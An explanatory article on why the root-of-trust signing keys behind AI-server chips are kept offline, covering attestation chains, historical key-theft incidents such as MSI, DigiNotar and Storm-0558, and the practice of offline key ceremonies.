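# Why the root-of-trust keys behind AI hardware are kept offline in physical custody

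## What a root-of-trust key is and which AI systems depend on one

A root of trust is a component or key that a computer system relies on without checking it against anything else. The servers that run AI models depend on a small number of private cryptographic keys, most of them held by the companies that design the processors. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA use some of these keys to sign the lowest-level software on their chips, and others to certify that a particular chip is genuine. Servers and customers accept these signatures automatically, so a person who copied one of the keys could produce counterfeits that pass the same checks as the originals.

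Google and Apple, for instance, say they keep their root-of-trust keys in offline devices that take several people to operate. Whether such precautions are worth the trouble depends on what someone could do with a stolen key.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

Public-key cryptography uses keys in pairs. The owner keeps the *private key* secret and gives the *public key* to anyone who wants it. The two keys are mathematically related, but no known practical method can derive the private key from a properly generated public key.

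A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, typically 32 or 48 bytes long regardless of the file's size. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different hash, and finding two files with the same hash is infeasible. Two people can therefore check that they have the same multi-gigabyte file by comparing a few dozen characters.

A signer makes a *digital signature* by hashing a message and running the hash through a calculation that requires the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that this exact message was signed with the private key, but not whether the signer obtained that key legitimately.

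A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular company, factory or chip. One key can sign the certificate of a second key, which signs the certificate of a third, and a verifier follows this *certificate chain* upward until it reaches a certificate it already has. The private key at the top is the *root key*, and the keys it certifies for everyday signing are *intermediate keys*. A root certificate is signed only with its own key, so people have to recognise it by other means, such as a published hash. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* gives such a hash for one of the company's roots.

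A *hardware security module*, or HSM, is a tamper-resistant device that holds private keys and signs with them without revealing them, even to the staff who use it. Authorised operators can still misuse a key, because the HSM will sign whatever they submit.

*Secure boot* is a start-up procedure in which each piece of software checks the signature on the next piece before running it. The first piece and the means to recognise the right public key are stored in read-only memory inside the chip, so an intruder cannot replace either.

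*Attestation* lets an outside party check what software a chip has loaded. The chip hashes the software as it loads (called *measuring*), signs the hashes, and sends the signed report to whoever requested it. *Securing the Boot Process*, an introduction to the subject in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that the recipient still has to judge whether that software deserves trust.

### Three keys that go by the same name

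People who speak of a "root-of-trust key" may have any of three secrets in mind, and they call for very different kinds of protection.

One kind of root-of-trust key is the *device key*, a secret unique to a single chip. NVIDIA burns a Device Identity Key into fuses on each H100, a GPU (the processor that does most AI computation), and only one security processor on the chip can read it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this design from patents, open-source driver code and messages the researchers intercepted between software and chip. A device key has to stay in its chip to be useful.

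However, the chip does not always hold the only copy of the secret. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that the vendor of a protected processor knows either the key that signs the chip's reports or the underlying secret. The certificate service described in AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) will issue certificates for firmware versions that AMD has not yet released, which would be hard to do without a way to compute the matching keys in advance. AMD uses a system of HSMs to generate each certificate on request, so any secrets that system needs must stay accessible to a running service.

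The *firmware-signing key* is the private key that must be used to sign a chip's lowest-level software before the chip will run it. With Intel's Boot Guard, the manufacturer writes the matching public key into one-time-programmable fuses at the factory and cannot switch the check off afterwards. An H100 checks its software in stages. Its read-only code authenticates the firmware of a first security processor, which then checks NVIDIA's signature on the next processor's software. In servers that have a separate security chip, that chip also authenticates the first processor's firmware.

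The last key is the *certifying key*, the root of the chain that identifies genuine chips. AMD's specification covers four server product lines, each with its own root key except Genoa and Siena, which share one. The root certifies one intermediate key per product, and the intermediate certifies individual chips. *Attestation*, the documentation of an open-source library for an older version of AMD's system, describes the root key as offline and the intermediate as online. NVIDIA lists a longer chain for the switch trays that link GPUs in its large systems: a common root, an intermediate at headquarters, and more intermediates at each manufacturing facility, which certify the devices there.

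A company can lock up the private half of a firmware-signing key or a certifying key because the chip or the verifier needs only the public half. The company uses the private half on its own premises, quite rarely in the case of a root key, and can keep it in a safe the rest of the time.

### Checking a server link by link

Suppose a company has trained a model and wants to run it on a rented server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. It has copied the encrypted weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to the server. The decryption key stays with a key broker, a service the company controls, which should release it only to a genuine machine in the right configuration. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the order of events.

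The server starts a confidential virtual machine, an environment whose memory the processor encrypts so that the server's owner cannot read it. The company's verifier then sends a *nonce*, a random number it has not used before. The server must include the nonce in its evidence, so it cannot reuse an earlier good report. The server returns two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU.

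Gu and colleagues traced the chain of certificates behind an H100 GPU's attestation report. The GPU signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware. The device key signs the attestation key's certificate, and NVIDIA's provisioning authority, an intermediate key, signs the device key's certificate. The chain continues from the provisioning authority's certificate to one for the GPU model and then to NVIDIA's root certificate, making five in all.

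At this point the verifier discards the root certificate that arrived with the chain and uses its own copy instead. Without that step, anyone could create a root, sign a full set of certificates under it, and present a chain in which every signature is valid. Everything else in the chain comes from a machine that the company has no reason to trust yet. The verifier also checks an online NVIDIA service to see whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

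The verifier checks the device's authenticity before the measurements in its report, the same order described by the Open Compute Project, which publishes specifications for data-centre hardware. An H100 report contains 64 measurement records. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's lists of approved hashes for the driver and firmware, confirms the lists' signatures through a separate certificate chain, and compares the hashes with the report's measurements. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* also includes fields for whether secure boot and the GPU's debugging facilities are enabled.

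The check on the processor's report is similar but shorter. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* tells the customer to fetch the certificate for that chip and firmware version from AMD, then the intermediate and root certificates, and validate the chain. If both reports pass, the broker sends the model key into the virtual machine over a secure channel, and the server decrypts the weights in protected memory. The broker keeps the key if the evidence is stale or the firmware is unexpected.

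### What the root key's holder could forge

The table works down the chain, showing what a server's operator could forge with the private root key. The theft is hypothetical, but the forgeries follow from how the verifier checks.

| Link | What a genuine one establishes | What the root key's holder could make |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate certificate | The maker has authorised this key to certify chips | An authority that the maker never set up |
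| Device certificate | This key belongs to one genuine chip | A certificate for a chip that does not exist |
| Attestation certificate | The key that signs reports belongs to that chip | A report-signing key on an ordinary laptop |
| Attestation report | The chip loaded the software with these hashes | Any hashes at all, with the correct nonce |

A forger can copy the approved hashes into the report because NVIDIA supplies them to every verifier. The forger also doesn't need to break any encryption, since each signature in the false chain is mathematically valid and the chain ends at the same root certificate that the verifier stores.

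In the example, either maker's root key would probably be enough for the operator to obtain the model's weights. With AMD's root key, the operator could forge the processor's report on a laptop, pair it with a genuine report from their own H100, and receive the model key directly. If the operator had NVIDIA's root key instead, the model key would go to a real virtual machine, but that machine would then pass the weights to a counterfeit GPU.

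Revocation checks would hinder a forger more with NVIDIA's certificates than with AMD's. NVIDIA's online service can return "good", "revoked" or "unknown". It should return "unknown" for a certificate that NVIDIA never issued, which would expose a forger who had no influence over the service. AMD instead publishes a list of revoked certificates, and an invented chip's certificate would not be on it. AMD's root key may also be used to sign revocation lists, so its holder could sign a list that leaves out inconvenient entries.

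A stolen certifying key would not unlock the memory of genuine chips already in use, and the thief would still have to be in a position to receive the encrypted weights and answer the challenge. But the holder of a root key can make up as many fake chips as they like. The loss of a device key, which attackers with physical access have extracted from some processors, is more limited. Sakurai explains that reports forged with a device key remain tied to one chip's identifier, so a verifier can learn to reject that chip.

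A stolen firmware-signing key lets altered firmware run on real hardware. On an H100, attestation might still catch the change, because altered firmware has a different hash and the thief would also need to get that hash onto the approved list. AMD ties its per-chip key to a set of firmware version numbers, so altered firmware that reported a current version number could be harder to detect.

### What rests on the chain today

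Any server whose chips check firmware signatures depends on a firmware-signing key, even if its owner does not use attestation. The certifying key matters to a smaller group, the users of *confidential computing*, in which hardware protects a workload from the owner of the machine it runs on. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and continues it in the newer Blackwell chips.

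Private inference is one use of AI that depends on root-of-trust keys. When somebody sends a medical question to a model on a rented server, the prompt and the answer normally pass through memory that the server's administrators could inspect. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes hardware that protects prompts, generated text and weights in the processor, in GPU memory and on the links between them. This protection holds only if the machine matches its attestation reports, and the user's evidence for that traces back to root keys from Intel or AMD for the processor and from NVIDIA for the GPU.

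Attestation can also show what a data centre is running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is not uncommon for outsiders to suspect an organisation of running a different program from the one it claims to run. A signed measurement gives them evidence to check. Attestation can also cover many components besides the GPU. For the switch system in its GB200 machines, NVIDIA lists separate identities for components that attest to the management controller's software, the processor's start-up firmware and the switch chips' firmware, each with a certificate chain that ends at an NVIDIA authority. In August 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, a common format for recording which software an AI system ran and under which policies, built on existing attestation standards. A TRACE record can be no more reliable than the hardware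 identity behind it, because a forged chip could supply a convincing record of computation that never took place.

The commercial pressure is strongest around model weights. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes distrust among three parties. The model's owner fears that the server operator will copy the weights, the operator fears malicious code in the owner's software, and the customer does not trust either of them with its data. NVIDIA's design keeps the model encrypted until attestation succeeds. It does not address flaws in the application, and the operator can still switch the service off.

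The Weight Custody Manifest, which OPAQUE released as a developer preview in September 2026, turns this kind of arrangement into an open standard. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique told Help Net Security that it "protects the model from the customer" (*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and contains a release policy. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key broker both sign it. The policy lists the hardware evidence the broker requires and the approved measurements of the serving software.

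To get the model weights, a server requests a single-use challenge from the broker. Its attestation evidence must tie together the challenge, the measurement of the running software and a temporary public key. The broker checks the certificate chains, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the model key to that temporary public key, so an intermediary who relays another machine's valid evidence cannot read the key. Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the server must also renew its permission on schedule or stop serving and wipe its copy of the key. He acknowledges that an approved measurement does not make software safe, because if the approved program can export the weights, the attested copy can too.

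OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The public demonstration instead runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder for the model key. It released the placeholder when Siddique gave it an approved measurement and withheld it when he changed the measurement. The reference software passes all 91 cases in the accompanying test suite, but the cases use synthetic certificate roots and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. Passing is good evidence that the policy logic works, but it doesn't show whether evidence from a physical chip chains up to an AMD, Intel or NVIDIA root key.

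A test on real hardware would settle that for a given machine, but it could not detect a stolen key because, as Help Net Security points out, a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an authorised key or one that an attacker has extracted from the hardware. The same limit applies to root keys, since the broker accepts any root listed in its configuration and cannot detect whether someone else has a copy of that root's private key.

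## Why a root key is kept off every network

A verifier can't distinguish a signature made by the owner from one made by a thief with a copy of the root key, so the owner has to stop anyone from copying it. The usual way is to keep the key *offline*, meaning that neither the device holding it nor any computer attached to that device ever connects to a network.

A root key is kept off every network because devices that trust it accept anything signed with it, so one theft affects all of them. The owner may be unable to replace the key afterwards, because chips can have its public half, or a hash of it, fixed in their silicon. The owner may also never learn of the theft, since copying a key leaves the original in place. Locking the key in a safe causes the owner little inconvenience, because it is needed for so few signatures.

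Companies have lost control of enough signing keys since 2011 that these steps can be checked against real incidents. None of the incidents below involved an AI chip maker's root key, but the keys were used for similar purposes.

### When nobody can change the key

In spring 2023, a ransomware group called Money Message broke into MSI, a Taiwanese maker of laptops and motherboards, and published 1.5 terabytes of its files. The files included four private keys for Intel's Boot Guard, covering 116 MSI devices, according to Matrosov and Pagani's *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (2025). *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), from Binarly, the firmware-security company where both men work, puts the number of devices at 166. But Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* also gives the figure 116,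 as the number of products Intel was investigating.

Binarly concluded that MSI had stored the keys in its source code. Most signing tools read the private key from an ordinary file, so developers can easily fall into this habit. Other researchers later signed altered firmware with the leaked keys and installed it on an MSI device. The same leak contained keys for signing firmware updates. With both sets, an attacker with administrator rights on a machine could replace its firmware from within the operating system, and the altered firmware would remain even if the hard drive were replaced.

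MSI could not revoke the Boot Guard keys, because nobody can rewrite the fuses that identify them. When Matrosov and Pagani scanned firmware released in 2025, they still found devices that relied on leaked Boot Guard keys. Some of those keys came from an earlier leak in 2022, which affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel.

PKfail, a flaw that Binarly disclosed in July 2024, had a better outcome because computer makers could replace the key. American Megatrends International (AMI) supplies start-up firmware to much of the industry. The firmware comes with a test version of the *Platform Key*, the master key that controls which software a computer's Secure Boot will accept. The test key's certificate is labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and AMI expects each computer maker to replace the key with its own, but many shipped the test key. The firmware accepts it because it checks signatures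 against the keys in its local database and does not check the certificate's label.

In January 2023 somebody, probably an employee of a contract manufacturer, posted the private half of one test key on the code-sharing site GitHub. It stayed there until June, protected by a four-character password. Binarly's researchers found test keys in almost 900 device models. *Secure Boot Key Management Insights* (Ounsworth and Beveridge, 2024) cites their count of 215 models with the leaked key. Slides from the security conference LABScon (2024) also list cash machines, payment terminals and voting machines among the affected equipment.

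Computers keep the Platform Key in rewritable memory, so a firmware update can replace it. The CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) tells owners to install such an update. By October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found insecure Platform Keys in almost none of that year's firmware. Owners of older machines depend on the maker still issuing updates. Intel told the CERT Coordination Center that it no longer supported the products in question.

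The keys at the base of a processor resemble MSI's more than AMI's. Intel embeds the public key for checking *microcode*, the processor's internal instructions, in the CPU itself. It burns another into the chipset's fuses to check the firmware of the management engine, a separate controller, as the firmware-security company Eclypsium explains. If someone copied the private key matching either one, Intel could warn its customers and change the next generation of chips, but chips already in service would keep accepting code signed with it unless their designers had built in a spare key or a way to disable the first.

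A company can limit the damage from any one theft by using more keys. Matrosov and Pagani counted 178 different Platform Keys in five years of Lenovo firmware and only seven in Acer's. One stolen Acer key would probably affect a larger share of the company's machines, but seven keys are much easier to keep track of than 178. AMD uses even fewer, with three server root keys.

### A theft that leaves nothing missing

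MSI found out about its keys because the thieves published them, which a spy would have no reason to do.

In 2016 Microsoft created a key to sign login tokens, which its mail servers accept as proof of a user's identity. The key was for consumer accounts only. In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that several investigators link to the Chinese government, began forging tokens with it. A flaw in Microsoft's checks let the group use those tokens to open business and government mailboxes too. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, counts 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

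The forgeries had valid signatures, so Microsoft did not detect them. The State Department's security staff found them in mid-June because the department paid extra for a detailed log of mailbox access and the staff had written their own alert for unusual entries. Microsoft could then invalidate the key in about a week because its own servers checked the signatures.

Microsoft found it much harder to learn how Storm-0558 had obtained the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider who copied the key at its creation to a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the group had probably used an engineer's hacked account to take the key from a diagnostic file, where a system crash in 2021 had left it. Microsoft soon realised it had no such file containing the key, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024. Nine months after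 discovering the intrusion, it still did not know how or when the theft happened, and could not rule out that the group had taken other keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board considered this far more serious than losing a key by known means, because the owner can't tell whether a thief could still get in the same way.

Microsoft could not have kept this kind of key in a safe, because its servers have to sign tokens all day. The episode is good evidence that a key can be taken without a trace, but it is little help in judging whether offline storage is practical.

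### Remote intrusion and physical entry

The records of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates to websites and government bodies, are evidence of how seldom a root key is needed. An intruder broke into its network in 2011, and the security firm Fox-IT investigated. *Black Tulip*, Fox-IT's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), lists 73 certificates in the database of DigiNotar's root server and 46,101 in that of its server for public websites. Staff could have fetched the root key from a safe for each of the 73, but DigiNotar left it on the same network as its other keys.

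The company kept its servers in an inner room that opened only to a hand scan and a PIN, behind an outer room with interlocking doors and a separate card system. The private keys were in an HSM, but the servers sent it signing requests over the internal network, so an intruder who controlled a server could send requests without entering either room.

The intruder began on 17 June with DigiNotar's public web servers, at least two of which ran outdated software, then moved into the office network and, on 1 July, into the segment that held the certificate servers. That segment had no direct connection to the internet, so the intruder relayed traffic through machines already under their control and worked on the servers by remote desktop. The intruder first tried to create certificates on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, when a broken routine check started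 working again.

Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates but could not be sure it had found them all. One was for Google's websites, and in August somebody used it to intercept traffic from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Browser makers responded by removing DigiNotar from their lists of trusted roots, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September. Browser makers could remove the root with a software update, but that would not help a chip that has its root in fuses.

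The HSM could sign only with an active key, and staff activated a key by inserting a smartcard and typing a PIN. Several keys, including the root, were active during the intrusion because the servers used them to sign lists of revoked certificates automatically. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found no sign that the intruder had misused the root, but they could not rule it out because the logs were on servers that the intruder controlled.

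The service for card payments had no automatic signing, and its smartcard was reportedly in a vault the whole time. The intruder compromised that server too, but its log shows no activity between 17 June and 22 July. A log from a compromised server is weak evidence on its own, but without the card the HSM had no active key, so it could not sign any request from the server. Fox-IT's recommendations included physically separating vital systems from untrusted networks as far as possible.

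DigiNotar's intruder could keep failing for eight days because a failed attempt lost only time. The intruder worked partly outside office hours and from behind a series of relay computers, and had apparently already been inside Comodo, another certificate company, that March. Storm-0558 has been similarly persistent. Investigators connect it to break-ins at Google in 2009 and at the security company RSA in 2011, where it stole the secrets behind a widely used login device. When Microsoft invalidated the stolen key in 2023, the group switched almost at once to phishing the same mailboxes.

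Keeping a root key offline takes away most of a remote attacker's advantages. An attacker has to travel to a particular building and get past its locks, alarms and staff. One who fails may be arrested, and any further attempt has to get past staff who are now on guard. Success is also hard to conceal, because a thief who cannot extract the key from an HSM has to take the device or use it on the spot. A foreign intelligence service could still attempt this, but it could not try dozens of companies in a month from an office in its own country. Employees who already have a reason to be in the room would have the best chance, so owners also divide control of the key among several of them.

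### Using a key without copying it

The intruder at DigiNotar never needed to take a key out of the HSM. The thieves who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, most of it in roughly 20 minutes, seem to have worked the same way.

A cryptocurrency exchange holds some of its customers' money in *hot wallets*, which stay online so that people can withdraw money at any hour, and the rest offline in *cold storage*. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* describes the system that checks each withdrawal against internal rules and then signs it with the hot wallet's key. The thieves who hacked Binance drained its hot wallets. According to The Block's *Inside the largest crypto hack on record* (2026), Binance first said that the thieves had got in through an engineer's compromised laptop and reached an internal service, and that it had found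 no leaked private key. The next day it reported further points of entry. In November Futurism reported that Binance's investigation had uncovered months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs concluded that Binance's signing system had signed the thieves' transactions. On Ethereum, the thieves used a technique that could have been mistaken for a phishing attack on a single wallet, but they emptied wallets on nine other blockchains with ordinary, correctly signed transfers. Because no key had been stolen, Binance had nothing obvious to revoke. Other companies helped it freeze about $3 billion of the assets, according to Geo News' *One hacked laptop, $6.3 billion gone* (2026), but some of the cryptocurrencies involved have no issuer that can freeze them.

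A networked root key would be an even better target for this method, because an intruder would need only one signature. If they got the root to certify an intermediate key of their own, they could use that certificate for years after the owner had cleaned up the network. Requests to an offline root have to be carried in by hand, so an intruder elsewhere has no signing service to call, though the people carrying a request may still bring the wrong file.

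Offline storage also does not protect a key that was weak when it was generated. In the summer of 2026, thieves stole bitcoin from owners of the Coldcard, a device made to keep keys offline. They had learned how the device generated recovery phrases, so they could repeat the process on their own computers and guess phrases that opened real wallets, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### Slow patches and lost keys

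The main complaint about an offline key is that it is slow to use. When someone finds a serious flaw in a chip's firmware, the maker wants to release a signed fix the same day, without waiting for several people to travel to a safe.

Microsoft's experience suggests that companies drop security procedures that interfere with running a service. Microsoft used to replace its consumer signing keys by hand, and infrequently, but it stopped altogether after the process contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021. As a result, the 2016 key, which it had meant to retire in March 2021, still worked when Storm-0558 used it two years later. If an owner had to take an offline root key out of the safe to sign every patch, it would be under similar pressure to leave the key plugged in.

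The standard solution is to sign patches with an intermediate key, so that the owner needs the root key perhaps only once every few years. Boot Guard already has two levels of keys. The fuses identify the first key, which is used mainly to sign a short file identifying the second, and the manufacturer uses the second to approve the start-up firmware. A manufacturer could lock the first key away and sign every update with the second. MSI lost that benefit by keeping both keys in the source code that the thieves took.

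An intermediate key that signs frequently has to be kept somewhere convenient, where an intruder may be able to reach it. A thief can sign anything the key covers until the owner revokes it. DigiNotar's known rogue certificates came from the servers that handled everyday requests, so an offline root would not have prevented the interception in Iran. It would have left the company with one key that the intruder could not have used. The company could have certified replacements with that key if browser makers had still been willing to trust it.

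Revoking a stolen intermediate key also usually requires the root key to sign a revocation notice, which every device must then receive and be able to act on. DigiNotar kept its root key active so that it could issue revocation lists automatically. The owner of an offline root signs these lists by hand, and in practice less often, so devices that rely on them may be notified of a theft later.

The other objection is that the owner may lose the key. A fire or hardware fault could destroy the only copy, and a forgotten PIN could make it unusable. Nothing would go wrong at first, because chips would keep running their current firmware and existing intermediates could still sign. But once the last intermediate expired or leaked, nobody could certify a new one that those chips would accept.

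Backups in separate places make that much less likely. However, each backup is another copy that someone could steal without the owner noticing, and a thief needs only the least protected one. Owners can reduce this risk by splitting the key into shares, so that a burglar who opens one safe does not get enough to sign with. To recover the key, they then need enough of the people holding shares to be available and to still have them.

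## Generating a root key and dividing control over it

Dividing a key among several people does little good if someone copied it when it was generated or can calculate it. Owners therefore create root keys in a *key ceremony*, a scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure. Much of the script covers the steps before the key is generated.

Three organisations outside the AI industry have described their ceremonies in unusual detail. CCAT, the astronomy project behind the *Offline Root Ceremony Playbook*, has published the commands for the ceremony it held in April 2026. Monzo, a British bank, has explained how it handles the root key for its internal certificates. The team behind CalyxOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, replaced its signing keys in early 2026 and wrote up what it learned.

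### Buying and checking the equipment

Someone who knows which laptop an organisation will use can tamper with it in transit. Monzo gives the example of COTTONMOUTH-1, a US intelligence device that looks like an ordinary USB cable but has a hidden radio implant. Buying the laptop unpredictably makes tampering much harder. The CalyxOS team picked a shop at random immediately before its ceremony and bought the laptop there. Monzo sends at least three employees to shops unannounced. They keep the purchase in sight until they have sealed it in a tamper-evident bag. Each of them signs the bag and writes down its number.

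The group of three also makes it harder for one dishonest buyer to swap the laptop. Distrust, a security company that publishes a key-management system called Trove, assumes that an attacker has always compromised at least one member of the team, so it wants two people to watch over the ceremony laptop from its purchase onward.

The main worry with an HSM is that somebody has already added their own administrator key, which would let them log in later. The CalyxOS team bought two YubiHSM 2 devices and wiped each one physically and through software. The manufacturer also ships each device with a standard login key, which the owner is supposed to destroy during set-up, as Yubico's *Backup and Restore Key Material* explains. A one-week security review, Trail of Bits' *Calyx Institute HSM Provisioning Ceremony Scripts* (2026), found three problems in the ceremony software. The most serious, rated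 medium, was that the checks after the factory reset could miss a rogue administrator key.

### Starting a clean computer with no network

Even a randomly chosen laptop could have malicious software that could copy the key, weaken it or show the operator false results. All three organisations therefore start the laptop from a disc or USB stick, with an operating system that runs in memory and is gone when they switch the machine off. Monzo has also removed its laptop's hard drive.

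To keep out remote intruders, CCAT's staff unplug the network cable and disable Wi-Fi and Bluetooth before they start the laptop. They then list its active network connections. If the list contains anything except the laptop's connection to itself, they stop the ceremony.

They also have to make sure that nobody has altered the ceremony software. CCAT's staff hash every file on the USB stick that holds their signing tools and compare the results with a list of expected hashes. This would catch a damaged file or careless tampering, but the list is on the same stick, so a careful attacker could have changed both the files and the list.

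CalyxOS had a better check because its disc image was *reproducible*, meaning that anyone who builds it from the published source code gets the same file. The operator computed the hash of the whole DVD and read it aloud for everyone to verify. A participant who had built the image at home would have noticed a substituted disc. However, the operator computed the hash in the copy of Windows that came with the laptop. A corrupted Windows could have displayed a false hash, so the check still depended on the randomly purchased laptop being free of tampering.

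### Creating the key

A private key has to be a number that nobody else can predict. An HSM normally generates one by measuring physical noise and using an algorithm to expand the result into as many random bits as the key needs, as the cryptographer Aumasson explains in *Hardening HSMs for Banking-Grade Crypto Wallets*. If the noise source is faulty, an attacker may be able to repeat the process and get the same key, much as the Coldcard thieves did with recovery phrases. Distrust addresses this by using two hardware sources, such as an HSM and a separate USB device. If the software mixes their outputs properly, an attacker has to predict both.

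CCAT's operator creates the root key with a single command to a Nitrokey HSM 2, another small USB device. The HSM generates the key internally, so malicious software on the laptop has no chance to copy it. The staff use a second HSM for the intermediate key. They plug in only one HSM at a time so that a command cannot go to the wrong device. At each swap, the witness compares the serial number on the screen with the one on paper.

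Before the ceremony ends, the root key signs a certificate for the intermediate key. The intermediate's certificate is valid for ten years and the root's for about 27.

### ROCA, a flaw from birth

Creating a key inside an HSM protects it from the laptop, but the owner has to trust the HSM's method for generating keys. In 2017 researchers discovered that Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips, had been using a flawed method since at least 2012. The flaw became known as ROCA.

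It affected RSA, a widely used signature system. An RSA private key consists of two large secret primes, and the public key contains their product. The system is secure only if nobody can work back from the product to the primes. A device can find a prime by picking large random numbers until one passes a test, but this is slow on a small chip. Infineon's software took a shortcut and built each prime *p* from a formula:

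p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. M is the same for every key of a given length, so only *k* and *a* are random. For a 2048-bit key, M is the product of the first 126 primes. This makes M almost as long as *p*, which leaves little room for *k*. Together *k* and *a* have about 310 bits of randomness, whereas a prime of this size should have about a thousand.

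That is still far too many possibilities to try one by one. But *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) presented a way to guess only part of the prime and calculate the rest. It adapted a known method that can reconstruct a whole prime from about half of its bits. Replacing M with one of its smaller divisors left just enough known bits for the method to work and far fewer values of *a* to try. A 2048-bit key then took at most about 21 billion guesses, at roughly a fifth of a second each. That is 141 years on one processor core, but an attacker can divide the work among thousands of cores. At 2017 prices, renting the computers would have cost up to $40,305 for a 2048-bit key, or half that on average, and up to $76 for a 1024-bit key.

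The attacker needs only the public key, so keeping the private key on its chip, in a good safe and guarded by several people does not prevent the attack. Testing the random number generator would not have exposed the problem, because the generator was not at fault. Chips with the flawed software had passed two respected security certifications, for which Infineon supplied the software only in compiled form.

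Nemec and colleagues found weak keys on more than half of the 130,152 Estonian citizens' identity cards they sampled. In November 2017 Estonia blocked the affected cards and began replacing their certificates, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). Ten of 41 laptops had a security chip that produced weak keys. The manufacturer permanently installs an identity key in these chips, so an owner whose identity key was weak had to replace the laptop. The researchers also tested 173 root certificates that browsers or operating systems trusted and found no weak keys.

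Owners who had generated their keys in other software and imported them into the chip were safe from ROCA. That is an argument against generating a root key inside an HSM, since most HSMs run code that outsiders cannot check for flaws. Distrust prefers to generate keys on an offline laptop with open-source software, but the laptop then briefly holds the whole key in memory, which is a risk if someone has tampered with it. Nemec and colleagues suggest having devices from unrelated manufacturers each contribute part of the key, which could reduce both risks but requires more complicated protocols.

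CCAT avoids ROCA because its root key uses elliptic curves, a kind of cryptography in which the private key is a random number within a certain range, so the chip doesn't have to construct primes. But Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) describes another flaw in Infineon's software, which could let an attacker recover elliptic-curve keys from a YubiHSM 2 with older firmware. Keeping the device in a safe does help against this flaw, because the attacker needs the device itself and specialised equipment.

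### Recording the fingerprint

After generating the key, the owner has to get the public key to the devices that will rely on it. An attacker who substitutes their own public key along the way does not need to steal the private key. The defence is to record the public key's *fingerprint*, a hash of the key or its certificate, while the witnesses are still present.

CCAT's operator copies the root certificate's fingerprint from the screen onto two sheets of paper, and the witness checks every character. They save another copy on the USB stick that carries the certificates out of the room and compare it with the paper. Every computer that later joins CCAT's system checks the root certificate against this fingerprint. A chip maker would have to take the same care with the hash it sends to the factory, because a wrong hash might be permanent.

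The staff check the fingerprint silently, although it is not secret. PINs are on paper in the same room, and CCAT doesn't want its operators to get into the habit of reading things aloud near phones that might be recording.

Staff carry five files out of the room on the USB stick, none of them secret. They put the root HSM in an envelope in a safe, along with the fingerprint sheets and the paper with its PINs. Anyone who opened that envelope could sign with CCAT's root key. The playbook also has no step for backing up the root key, so if the HSM failed, CCAT would probably have to create a new root and install it on every computer.

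### The encrypted backup at CalyxOS

In August 2025, the CalyxOS project paused all releases, including security updates, after one of its founders left. LWN's *Some turbulence at CalyxOS* (2025) reported that the project recommended uninstalling the operating system and expected the pause to last four to six months. The team said it had no reason to think anyone had compromised its keys, but it could not rule out forgotten copies of keys kept as files, so it decided to generate new ones.

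CalyxOS chose the YubiHSM 2 partly because it was available and partly because it cost about $650, while other devices cost thousands or tens of thousands. However, CalyxOS supports more than 20 phone models and needs about 50 signing keys, more than the device can store.

The team solved this with *key wrapping*. The HSM encrypts each signing key with a master key, called the *wrap key*, and the team stores the encrypted result on an ordinary computer. To use a signing key, someone loads the encrypted file into the HSM, which decrypts it internally. The team can back up these files like any others, because a thief who copies them can't use them without the wrap key.

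The wrap key needs a backup too, since every signing key would be lost if the HSMs failed. An unencrypted copy would bring back the original problem, so the team decided to split the wrap key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it.

The YubiHSM 2 cannot split a key itself. Yubico's *Key Splitting and Key Custodians* recommends running a set-up program on the computer the HSM is plugged into, with all the shareholders present. The CalyxOS team points out that this program briefly holds the wrap key in the computer's memory. It instead wrote its own small, reproducible program, using a library it had chosen with its security auditors. The team could inspect this program, but splitting a key outside the HSM still exposes the key to the computer. The precautions with the laptop therefore mattered more than they would have if the key had stayed inside the HSM.

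At the ceremony, the team's scripts created the wrap key, split it into shares and loaded the key into both HSMs, one for daily use and one as a spare. They encrypted each share so that only its holder could read it. They also created separate login keys for the person who signs releases, the administrator and the auditor.

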